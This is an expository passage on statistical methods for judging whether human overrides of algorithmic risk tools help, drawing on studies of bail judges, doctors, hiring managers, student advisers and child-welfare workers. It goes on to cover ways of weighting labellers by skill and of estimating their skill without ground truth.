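Rambachan tests whether a decision-maker's choices show errors even under assumptions that favor the decision-maker. His test allows for any private information and any view of how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other, and it looks for choices that no combination of the two could explain.

Suppose a doctor sends patients home when their risk, given everything the doctor knows, is below some cut-off, and admits the rest. If the doctor judges risk accurately, no group sent home can have a higher average risk than any group admitted, because the cut-off separates them. Now suppose 9% of the patients with a fast pulse whom the doctor sends home have events, and bounds from other teams show a rate of at most 6% for the patients the doctor admits after a recent fall. Then the doctor has ranked patients wrongly. Admitting more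 of those with a fast pulse and fewer of those who fell would prevent more events with the same number of beds.

Rambachan proves that this comparison is the complete test for a broad class of preferences. For judges, he writes it as

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁)

Here μ₁ is the observed failure rate among released defendants with a given record, and μ̄₀ is the highest possible failure rate among detained defendants with that record. The record has two parts, x₀ and x₁. The judge's cut-off may depend on x₀, for example if the judge is harsher towards one race, but x₁ may affect only the judge's estimate of risk. The maximum and minimum are taken over all values of x₁ with x₀ fixed. If the inequality fails, no combination of such preferences and private information can make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

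The test has no power unless researchers specify which recorded features shouldn't affect the cut-off and put bounds on the missing outcomes. If every feature might change the cut-off, a suitable set of cut-offs can explain almost any pattern of decisions. And if the missing outcomes could take any value, the judge might have correctly foreseen that every detained defendant would abscond. Rambachan gets the bounds from the near-random assignment of judges, using the same reasoning that narrowed the hospital's range to between 3.6% and 8.6%.

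He estimates that at least 20% of New York judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases never did worse than the judges by his measure, and in some versions improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm replace these judges entirely could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

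The 20% is a minimum, and the judges who passed the test may also have made mistakes that it couldn't detect. Failing the test doesn't prove that someone made a prediction mistake either, because x₁ may include a feature that doesn't belong there. For example, a doctor at the invented hospital might use a lower risk cut-off for admitting patients who live alone, because nobody would find them if they collapsed. The test could then indicate a prediction mistake, even though the doctor predicted the risk correctly and had a good reason for the lower cut-off.

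## Testing whether overrides improve on the system, and whose do

Doctors can make prediction mistakes and still know things that would improve the tool. The hospital therefore has to ask separately whether its doctors have information the tool lacks, and whether they make better decisions than the tool would.

If the estimates for the invented hospital are right, 40 of the 1,000 patients would have had a serious event at home, and the 200 the doctors admitted include 16 of them. Admitting 200 patients at random would have caught 8 on average, so the doctors did twice as well as chance. The example has so far given every patient the same risk, but suppose the tool can also rank them, and the 200 it ranks as riskiest include 20 of the 40. The tool advised sending even these patients home because its stated risks are too low, but a tool can rank patients well even when its percentages are wrong.

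In a *matched-rate comparison*, the human and the system take an action equally often. Here, each admits 200 patients. The doctors do worse, scoring 16 to the system's 20. Here are the same patients divided by what the doctors did, with the number in each group who would have had an event at home.

| | Doctors admitted | Doctors sent home |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's 200 riskiest patients | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) |
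| The other 800 | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 14 of 680 (2.1%) |

In both rows, the patients the doctors admitted were in more danger than those they sent home. Knowing the doctor's decision as well as the row could therefore improve an estimate of a patient's danger.

How much this helps depends on the number of beds. With exactly 200, the tool's selection is still best, because even the patients in it whom the doctors would have sent home are at higher risk than anyone in the second row. With only 80 beds, admitting the patients whom both the tool and the doctors would admit would catch 10 events, compared with 8 for 80 patients drawn at random from the tool's top 200. With no fixed limit, the hospital's 4.8% cut-off would admit every group except the last, for a total of 320 patients and 26 events. Since preventing one event offsets the burden of 21 admissions, that policy has a net benefit equal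 to the burden of 226 admissions, compared with 220 for the tool's 200 patients and 136 for the doctors' 200. The doctors' knowledge therefore adds a little to the tool, but replacing the tool's ranking with the doctors' decisions would lose a lot.

The table doesn't prove that the doctors had private information. The top 200 patients differ among themselves, and the doctors may have admitted the ones the tool ranked highest. The result could also be luck. Doctors who knew only each patient's row, and admitted the same number from each row, would have caught 11 events on average and 16 or more about one time in 20.

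### Swapping decisions between matching patients

ExpertTest, the procedure that Alur and colleagues applied to patients with bleeding in the gut, deals with both problems by comparing patients whose records match. It tests the hypothesis that, once we know what is in the record, the doctor's decision is no further help in predicting the outcome. In symbols, Y (the outcome) and Ŷ (the decision) are independent given X (the record). The steps are:

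1. Pair up patients whose records are identical, or as close as possible, using each patient only once.
2. Count the errors in the real decisions, meaning needless admissions and mistaken discharges.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and swap the two decisions if it lands heads. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole shuffle 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that did better than the real decisions, counting ties as half. This is, near enough, the p-value, the probability that doctors who knew nothing beyond the record would do this well by luck.

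Most pairs don't affect the count, because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In the rest, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed admission. If they chose the right one, swapping the decisions adds a missed event and a needless admission, and if they chose the wrong one, it removes one of each. The result is therefore the same however the hospital weighs the two kinds of mistake.

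In the smallest version of the bleeding study, with 100 pairs, only six pairs could affect the result. The doctors had chosen correctly in five and wrongly in one. A shuffle beats the real decisions only if it swaps the wrong pair and none of the five right ones, which has a probability of 1 in 64. The probability of a tie is 6 in 64. Counting ties as half gives a p-value of 4 in 64, or 6.25%, close to the 6.1% from Alur and colleagues' shuffles. That is weak evidence, but with 250 pairs the split was 12 to 1 and the p-value fell to 0.3%. With 500 pairs or more, including the 42-to-2 split described earlier, the p-value was about 0.1%, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can produce.

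The coin toss is fair only if the records match. If one patient's record makes admission slightly more likely, the right probability of a swap isn't exactly one half. Let ε be the largest such discrepancy among L pairs. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm can then rise by up to

1 − (1 − ε)^L

If the records in each pair are identical, ε is zero and so is the extra risk. But if ε is only 0.001 and there are 1,000 pairs, the extra risk can reach 63%, which makes the guarantee worthless. The bleeding score has nine coarse inputs, so the researchers could find 1,000 exact pairs. There would be hardly any exact pairs for a tool that uses hundreds of facts about each patient.

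The hospital could instead pair patients who have the same score from the tool. A positive result would show that the doctors add something to this tool, perhaps only because the tool makes poor use of the record. A positive result can also occur without good judgement about individuals. If one doctor works nights, sees sicker patients and admits nearly everyone, that doctor's admissions will be correlated with bad outcomes even if the doctor never looks at a patient. A negative result isn't conclusive either, because few pairs may differ in both decision and outcome.

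### Advisers who change the outcome

Alur and colleagues also point out that their test doesn't allow for decisions that change the outcome. If admission to hospital prevents serious events, the patients a good doctor admits will have few of them, and the doctor will look like a bad predictor.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for people whose job is to change the outcome. At Georgia State University, an early-warning system flagged students at academic risk, and advisers met the students and decided how to help them. A randomised trial had already found that the programme raised grades and graduation rates. The researchers asked whether the advisers' own judgement had contributed to these gains.

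The researchers call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm couldn't see, and that fact makes the action more helpful. In an example based on a real case, a student's medical condition makes it hard to walk far, so the adviser plans a timetable with classrooms close together. The researchers prove that records of students, actions and outcomes can't establish that an action meets this definition, because the same records could come from advisers who helped or from advisers who acted on students who would have done well anyway.

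The researchers can still test for the pattern that expert targeting would normally leave. They paired students with similar records and swapped the advisers' actions between them. They looked for links with worse outcomes as well as better ones, because students in trouble may get the most help and still finish below average. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that five of the 20 kinds of action were linked to outcomes. Developing a degree plan was linked to high grades, and recommending a schedule was linked to returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with degree progress and telling the student to make an appointment were all linked to lower grades. These five made up 5,615 of the advisers' 8,385 actions, so the researchers estimate that 67% of the actions were potentially expertly targeted.

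That estimate is generous because it counts every action of the five kinds, and the test can't tell which ones drew on outside knowledge. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule are probably planning to come back, whatever the adviser says. The researchers also matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, so an adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades might appear to have outside knowledge, even though an algorithm could easily use those grades. The advisers' notes are better evidence of outside knowledge, because they mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that the administrative data didn't contain.

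### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

None of this shows that people make better decisions than the system. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges make better bail decisions than an algorithm, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

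Simply comparing misconduct rates (missed court dates and new arrests) would confuse skill with strictness. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 90 of 100 defendants. A judge who prefers to release 80 has to override it at least ten times. If the judge agrees with the algorithm's risk ranking and detains the ten riskiest of those 90, the judge is stricter than the algorithm but no better or worse at predicting misconduct.

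Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. The strict judge in the invented court has a Δ of zero because the judge and the algorithm release the same 80 people. Suppose instead that the judge releases a different 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, while only 10 of the algorithm's 80 would have. Then Δ is 15% minus 12.5%, or 2.5 percentage points, and this difference can come only from the choice of whom to release. Some of the people the algorithm would release were in jail, so the researchers estimated the misconduct rate under the algorithm by extrapolating across judges who had received similar defendants.

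On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. As mentioned earlier, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. As many as 69% did no better than someone releasing the same number of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the published version, in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

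The averages support the result for random choice, implausible as it sounds. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. That 9% has a wide margin of error, however. The 69% is uncertain too, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

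The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. The share was at least 87% when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and used best- and worst-case bounds for the remaining defendants. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 74% in every group when they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. But the result depends on judges receiving similar defendants. If the researchers had not used that fact, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

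Ben-Michael and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, compared a widely used risk tool with a single judge. The tool's recommendations were less accurate than the judge's own decisions and produced more false alarms, but the comparison was not made at matched rates. The judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases, according to Harvard Gazette (2024), and one of the researchers, Jim Greiner, thought its makers had set it to be too harsh. If so, a different cut-off might have narrowed the gap, and the judge's lead is weak evidence of which of the two ranked defendants better.

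### What set the best judges apart

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm with the rest, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges for whom the data are unclear. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar records. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

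The groups also used the recorded facts in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to predict its release decisions from those facts, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had followed their model's predictions. The two models performed almost identically. High-skill judges did better than their model, and low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Goldberg's clinicians, described earlier, also did worse than formulas that imitated them, but they had no outside information to add. The high-skill judges apparently had information beyond the recorded facts and used it well.

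The written report that judges received contained facts that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, though these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

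Low-skill judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change.

Part of the best judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them can have a low misconduct rate without being good at choosing whom to release. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on the reasons for the difference as suggestive.

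Even if most overrides make matters worse, pressing judges to follow the algorithm may not improve outcomes. Elections put similar pressure on judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

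### Exceptions in hiring

If managers overrule a hiring test only when they know better, overruling it more often should get them better staff. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) tested this prediction in *Discretion in Hiring* at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while passing over another with a better rating.

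The researchers measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and firms paid for several weeks of training at the start. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants. These managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, because the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

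Hiring rates are nearly matched in this comparison, since a firm with ten vacancies hires ten people whether or not the manager follows the test. Its main weakness is that Hoffman and colleagues could see who had applied and who had started work, but not who had received an offer. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception in the data even though the manager didn't choose to make one. Locations that struggle to attract good applicants might have both more of these false exceptions and higher turnover. The researchers tried to limit this problem by accounting for the applicants available to each manager.

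The study also doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Managers could have had good reasons for some and been biased or mistaken about others, with the bad exceptions outweighing the good ones on average. A high override rate identified the worst decision-makers among these managers but was unrelated to skill among the bail judges, so it isn't always a sign of poor judgment.

### Departures from medical guidelines

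Guidelines recommend when to give blood thinners to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Doctors often depart from this advice, and they may have good reason to, because the drugs help some patients more than others. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how the benefit varies, and compared the results with doctors' prescriptions. Measurable differences in benefit didn't justify most of the departures. The researchers estimate that stricter adherence to the guidelines could prevent 24% more strokes.

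The trials solve the problem of hidden outcomes because chance decided who received the drug. But they can reveal only differences tied to recorded facts. If a doctor withholds a blood thinner because the patient keeps falling, and nobody recorded the falls, the decision will look unjustified. In a later presentation, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) note that trials also usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often have no advice on complicated ones. Such patients are common. One in five people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, has at least five chronic conditions.

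Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Doctors presumably want the best treatment for themselves and their families, so these departures may reflect expertise about when the guidelines don't apply. But the study compared adherence rather than health outcomes, and people with medical knowledge can still be overconfident about their own care.

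### When the score was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a technical fault gave them wrong risk scores. The workers decide which reports to investigate. A tool scored each report from 1 to 20 and marked the most serious ones for mandatory investigation, which workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval. For more than a year, some of the tool's inputs were wrong, often because the software recorded a zero instead of the actual value. The researchers later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen.

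Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake because of the fault. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When they did investigate, social workers opened a case for more than half of the reports whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. Nobody had yet discovered the fault, so workers seldom knew that a score was wrong, but they apparently still recognised serious reports.

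The workers took the tool into account. After its introduction, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than before, though they still investigated about 45% of reports overall. They could still look at each family's records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, and wonder whether people who had only ever worked with the tool would do as well.

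These results don't show that the workers could beat a properly functioning tool. The study judged their decisions against the score the tool would have given if it had worked correctly, so a worker could do well by reading a record that the software had failed to load. Some of the workers' decisions may have drawn on what callers told them, but the study can't separate that from what they read in the records.

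### Why the results differ

The bleeding, advising and hotline studies tested whether people's decisions reflected something missing from the system or from the score it displayed. The bail, hiring and guideline studies tested whether people did better by departing from the advice. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people's decisions can easily reflect something missing from the system without improving on its advice, as at the invented hospital.

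The people in these studies also had very different chances to learn something new. Hotline workers listened to the caller, and advisers held more than 5,000 meetings with students. The bail judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they asked the defendant few or no questions. The algorithm already used many of the facts in the report, and some of the other facts predicted little.

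An error in the system's inputs is also easier to correct than an uncertain forecast. A worker who sees three earlier investigations in a family's file can tell that something is wrong with a low score. A judge who thinks a defendant's risk is higher than the predicted 20% has no such record to point to, and will seldom find out whether the hunch was right. The hotline's faulty scores gave workers more opportunities to help than a working tool would have, much as knowing that someone has a broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula that predicts they will go to the cinema.

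So a hospital shouldn't expect an override rate, or the results of a study of judges, to settle whether its doctors improve on its tool. It would do better to identify the kinds of cases in which the doctors know something relevant, such as recent changes in a patient's condition, and test those separately.

### Ranking people on few cases

Even if one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a ranking based on a few cases per judge won't reliably identify which ones do, because it mostly measures luck. Suppose 50 equally skilled doctors each override the invented tool 20 times to admit a patient, and each of those patients has an 8% chance of being in danger. About nine of the doctors will have admitted nobody in danger, and three or four will have a success rate of 20% or more. A hospital that ranked the doctors by these results would reward the second group and retrain the first, but different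 doctors would probably be at the top and bottom the next year.

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each person's result towards the group's average, and moves it further when there is less evidence:

adjusted rate = average + w × (own rate − average)

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + variance due to luck)

The true variance measures how much doctors really differ, and the variance due to luck shrinks with every additional case. Suppose the doctors' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around the 8% average. A doctor who was right in 5 of 25 overrides has a raw rate of 20%, but w is only 0.23, so the adjusted rate is 10.8%. Another doctor was right in 48 of 400, a raw rate of 12%, but w is 0.83, so the adjusted rate is 11.3%. The second doctor now ranks higher because an above-average rate over 400 cases is much less likely to be luck.

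The hospital can't observe the 3 points directly, but it can estimate them from the spread of the raw rates. Suppose doctors with 100 overrides each have raw rates with a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck alone would produce 2.7. The true figure is then the square root of 4² − 2.7², or about 3. If luck alone would produce 4 points, the data contain no evidence that the doctors differ, and the hospital should treat them all as average.

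Angelova and colleagues checked whether the differences between judges lasted. They made a shrunken estimate of each judge's performance relative to the algorithm from the first half of the judge's cases, then compared it with performance in the second half. A judge whose estimate was one percentage point worse in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second. This suggests real differences in skill, though the standard error of 0.27 is large, and the check covered only the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half.

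Even so, the researchers say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess each judge reliably. They could still estimate the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm by averaging the judges' probabilities of having done so. Counting the judges whose raw results were worse would have given a share well below 90%, because when most judges do worse than the algorithm, random error misclassifies more of the worse judges as better than the reverse.

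Shrinkage corrects only for luck. If one doctor at the invented hospital treats mostly frail patients, more of that doctor's admissions will turn out to be justified. With enough cases, the adjusted rate will stay high even if the doctor admits people at random. The hospital would have to compare each doctor with the tool on the same patients and at the same admission rate before shrinking the difference. It should also choose carefully which group's average to shrink towards, because pulling a heart specialist's results towards the average for newly qualified doctors could hide the specialist's expertise.

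## Turning overrides into training labels when people differ in skill

Once a hospital has some idea of how skilled its doctors are, it can use that when it retrains its tool. Retraining requires a label for each past case. When nobody knows how an admitted patient would have done at home, the hospital might ask three reviewers to read the case and use the majority answer as the label.

### When the majority should lose

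Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the hospital would do better to listen only to the best reviewer. A majority vote would need about 40 independent reviewers with 60% accuracy to match that one person.

A weighted vote avoids this. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, discuss the best weights, which Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982. A reviewer who is right with probability p gets the weight

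w = log(p / (1 − p))

using the natural logarithm. The best reviewer's weight is 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each. If the best reviewer disagrees with the other two, the vote is 2.20 against 0.82, and the best reviewer prevails. The difference corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the best reviewer is right in 80% of these disputes. The hospital can train its tool on that 80% instead of treating the answer as certain.

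No other rule makes fewer errors if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the hospital knows their accuracies and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the answers aren't equally likely, the hospital can add the logarithm of the starting odds to the total, because each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Only 8% of the invented hospital's overrides involved a patient in danger, so it would add −2.44. Even if all three reviewers thought that a patient had needed admission, the probability that they were right would be only 64%.

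The formula can also fail when accuracies are estimated from only a few cases. A reviewer who gets the first three right has a perfect record and so receives infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight p − ½, which would be 0.4 for the best reviewer and 0.1 for each of the others. This weight is never infinite, but it can give an exceptionally good reviewer too little influence. The hospital could instead shrink each estimated accuracy towards the average before calculating the weights.

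### Estimating skill without the right answers

The hospital still has to find out who is right 90% of the time, and it has no ground truth to compare the reviewers with. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

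1. Assume that the current answers are correct, and calculate how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake.
2. Assume that those error rates are correct, and recalculate the probability of each answer in each case.

In the second step, the probability that the answer to a case is k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × θ₃(k)

Here π(k) is the share of all cases with answer k, and each θ(k) is the probability that a reviewer would have voted as they did if k were correct. Each round changes the answers and error rates a little, and the method stops when they settle. Dawid and Skene describe the method as slow but sure.

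In the example, the best reviewer agrees with the majority in 82% of cases and each of the others in 76%. These are poor estimates of their accuracy, but they rank the reviewers correctly. Repeating the steps on enough cases gradually moves the estimates to 90% and 60%.

This is possible because more accurate people agree with others more often. The best reviewer agrees with each of the other two in 58% of cases, while those two agree with each other in 52%. If a reviewer is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two reviewers agree in a share (1 + a₁a₂)/2 of cases if their mistakes are independent and each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. The three agreement rates give products of the reviewers' a values of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the best reviewer, a² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so a is 0.8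 and p is 90%.

Dawid and Skene's method also accounts for reviewers who recognise one answer better than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item and error rates that depended on the true category. The method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for both a majority vote and a rule that gave each person a single reliability weight.

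### When reviewers share an error

The method can fail badly when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the two weaker reviewers are still right 60% of the time, but they trained together and now give the same answer in 90% of cases. With plenty of data, the method would reach the following estimates.

| Reviewer | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if the weaker two share errors |
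|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Third | 60% | 60% | 95% |

The wrong estimates reproduce the pattern of votes exactly, so the hospital couldn't detect the problem by checking their fit. When the best reviewer disagrees with the other two, the method assigns a probability of more than 99% to those two being right, but they are right in only 15% of such cases. Overall, 64% of the method's labels are correct.

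Torrance (1994) describes the same pattern, in which methods of this kind underestimate the error rates of observers who depend on one another and overestimate those of any independent observer in the group. Torrance considers these methods most dangerous when the condition is rare and false alarms are common, as in the invented hospital, where 4% of patients were in danger and doctors overrode the tool for 19.2% of the rest.

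Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine AI models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main test φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have led to fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 70.7%. On three other tests, the method was at most 0.8 points better than a majority vote.

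People in the same study shared fewer errors. Kohli treats the human annotators as interchangeable and estimates that ten of them were worth between four and six independent votes.

Adding reviewers who see the earlier decision may not help. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove that a system that wrongly treats approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a false label as people with the same bias keep approving it. They propose tracking two explanations for agreement, that the label is correct and that a shared bias supports it. Sometimes no number of further approvals can distinguish these explanations, but asking for a fresh answer can. The hospital could therefore give the case to a doctor from elsewhere and withhold the original decision, instead of asking a colleague to confirm it.

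### Weighting clinicians by skill

Dawid and Skene's method needs several opinions on at least some of the same cases, but most overrides come from one doctor who saw one patient. Singh and colleagues propose comparing each clinician with a model of which treatment is better instead of with other reviewers. If the system recommends r and a clinician could choose a instead, their model gives the probability that the clinician prefers a as

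1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(a) − R(r)]))

R is the value of an action for this patient under this payment arrangement. The larger the difference in value, the more likely the clinician is to choose the better action. How much more likely depends on β, which rises with skill:

β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here κ is the clinician's skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers whose values Singh and colleagues don't specify. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 3 and one action is better by 1 unit. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 then chooses it 96% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 chooses it 75% of the time.

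During training, β also multiplies each clinician's contribution, so the system learns more from skilled clinicians. This matters most for treatments that are good but difficult to start, like the heart-failure drug that 35 of 50 clinicians were too unsure of their skill to prescribe. Suppose those 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist and the other 15, who are more skilled, start the drug. A model that weights all 50 equally learns that referral is better, an error that Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*.

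Whether the weights keep the system from suppressing the advice depends on the values of β₀ and β₁. Because β appears in the formula and again as a weight, each clinician's initial pull on the estimate is proportional to β². With the values above, β is 3.2 for clinicians with a skill of 0.9 and 1.1 for those with a skill of 0.2. The 15 skilled clinicians have a combined pull of 154, against 42 for the other 35, so the model learns that starting the drug is better. If β₀ were 1 and β₁ were 0.5, the skilled clinicians' combined pull would be only 32, against 42 for the others, and the system would still suppress the advice.

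The formula also doesn't quite fit the problem. Because β is always positive, the formula predicts that even the least skilled clinicians will choose the better action more than half the time. It models a lack of skill as random error, but the 35 clinicians all err in the same direction. Weighting reduces the influence of their choices but doesn't explain them. A more realistic formula might include a separate term for each clinician's reluctance to attempt a difficult treatment.

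A clinician who has never started a drug may be right to refer the patient, even though a more experienced colleague should start it. A hospital that labelled the referral as an error might push the clinician to attempt a treatment they couldn't carry out safely. Singh and colleagues therefore estimate the value of the treatment separately from the clinician's ability to deliver it.

### Scoring people with a model they trained

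The hospital doesn't know the clinicians' skill or the treatments' true value, so Singh and colleagues alternate between estimating the two. They hold the values fixed and score each clinician by how well the model predicts that clinician's choices. Then they hold the scores fixed, use them as weights to update the values, and repeat. This can work only if clinicians differ in skill, because otherwise there is no contrast to learn from.

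The procedure is circular, since clinicians help train the model that then scores them. Suppose it starts by giving all 50 clinicians equal weight. The first version of the model favors referral because 35 of them refer. It predicts the choices of those 35 better than the choices of the other 15, so it gives the 35 higher skill scores. In the next round their choices count for even more, and the model becomes more confident in referral, which is the wrong answer.

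Singh and colleagues would set the initial skill scores from credentials, experience and specialty, which could help guide the process correctly. But they would also count all overrides equally during a new system's first four to eight weeks, when this error could become established.

Starting from credentials doesn't help if the most experienced clinicians are wrong. Suppose the 15 learned at the same teaching hospital to avoid a useful drug, while the other 35 prescribe it correctly. The weights that preserved good advice in the earlier example would now let the 15 outvote everyone else. Singh and colleagues call this *amplification bias*, and warn that the model would adopt the shared error faster than if it weighted everyone equally. They also warn that skilled clinicians may, for no medical reason, override differently for minority patients. Their framework has no safeguard against that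 yet, and they say it would need one before large-scale deployment.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal an aim

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data on doctors' choices would be enough to separate good judgement from error. They divide the explanation of someone's behaviour into an aim and a planner, which turns the aim into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. For any aim, some planner would turn it into the behaviour we observe, even if we have watched the person for so long that we can predict every action.

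For example, a doctor who admits frail patients may want to protect them and be good at it. A doctor who wanted to harm them but got every decision backwards would admit the same patients, and so would a doctor who had no aim and followed a fixed habit.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the aim and the planner. Putting a minus sign in front of both reverses the explanation without changing the behaviour, and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation that the doctor wants to help is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the doctor wants to harm but always fails.

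The explanation that a doctor wants to do whatever the doctor does is about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann think that realistic explanations are longer, because they have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They argue for this but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since an odd enough language could make any explanation short.

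The methods above have the same sign ambiguity. In Singh and colleagues' formula, changing the sign of both β and the difference in value leaves every prediction the same. Dawid and Skene's method has a mirror-image solution in which the three reviewers are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time and all the labels are reversed. Singh and colleagues rule out the reversed version by requiring β to be positive, and starting Dawid and Skene's method from the majority vote usually leads it away from the reversed solution. Both choices assume that people are right more often than wrong, which the overrides alone can't confirm.

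Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they are beliefs about what people want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. Researchers can also build in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate how strong they are. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

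A hospital can safely assume that its doctors don't want to harm patients, so it can set aside the most extreme explanations for their overrides. But it can't so easily rule out the more ordinary causes described earlier, such as inexperience or a fee.

### Using outcomes as an anchor

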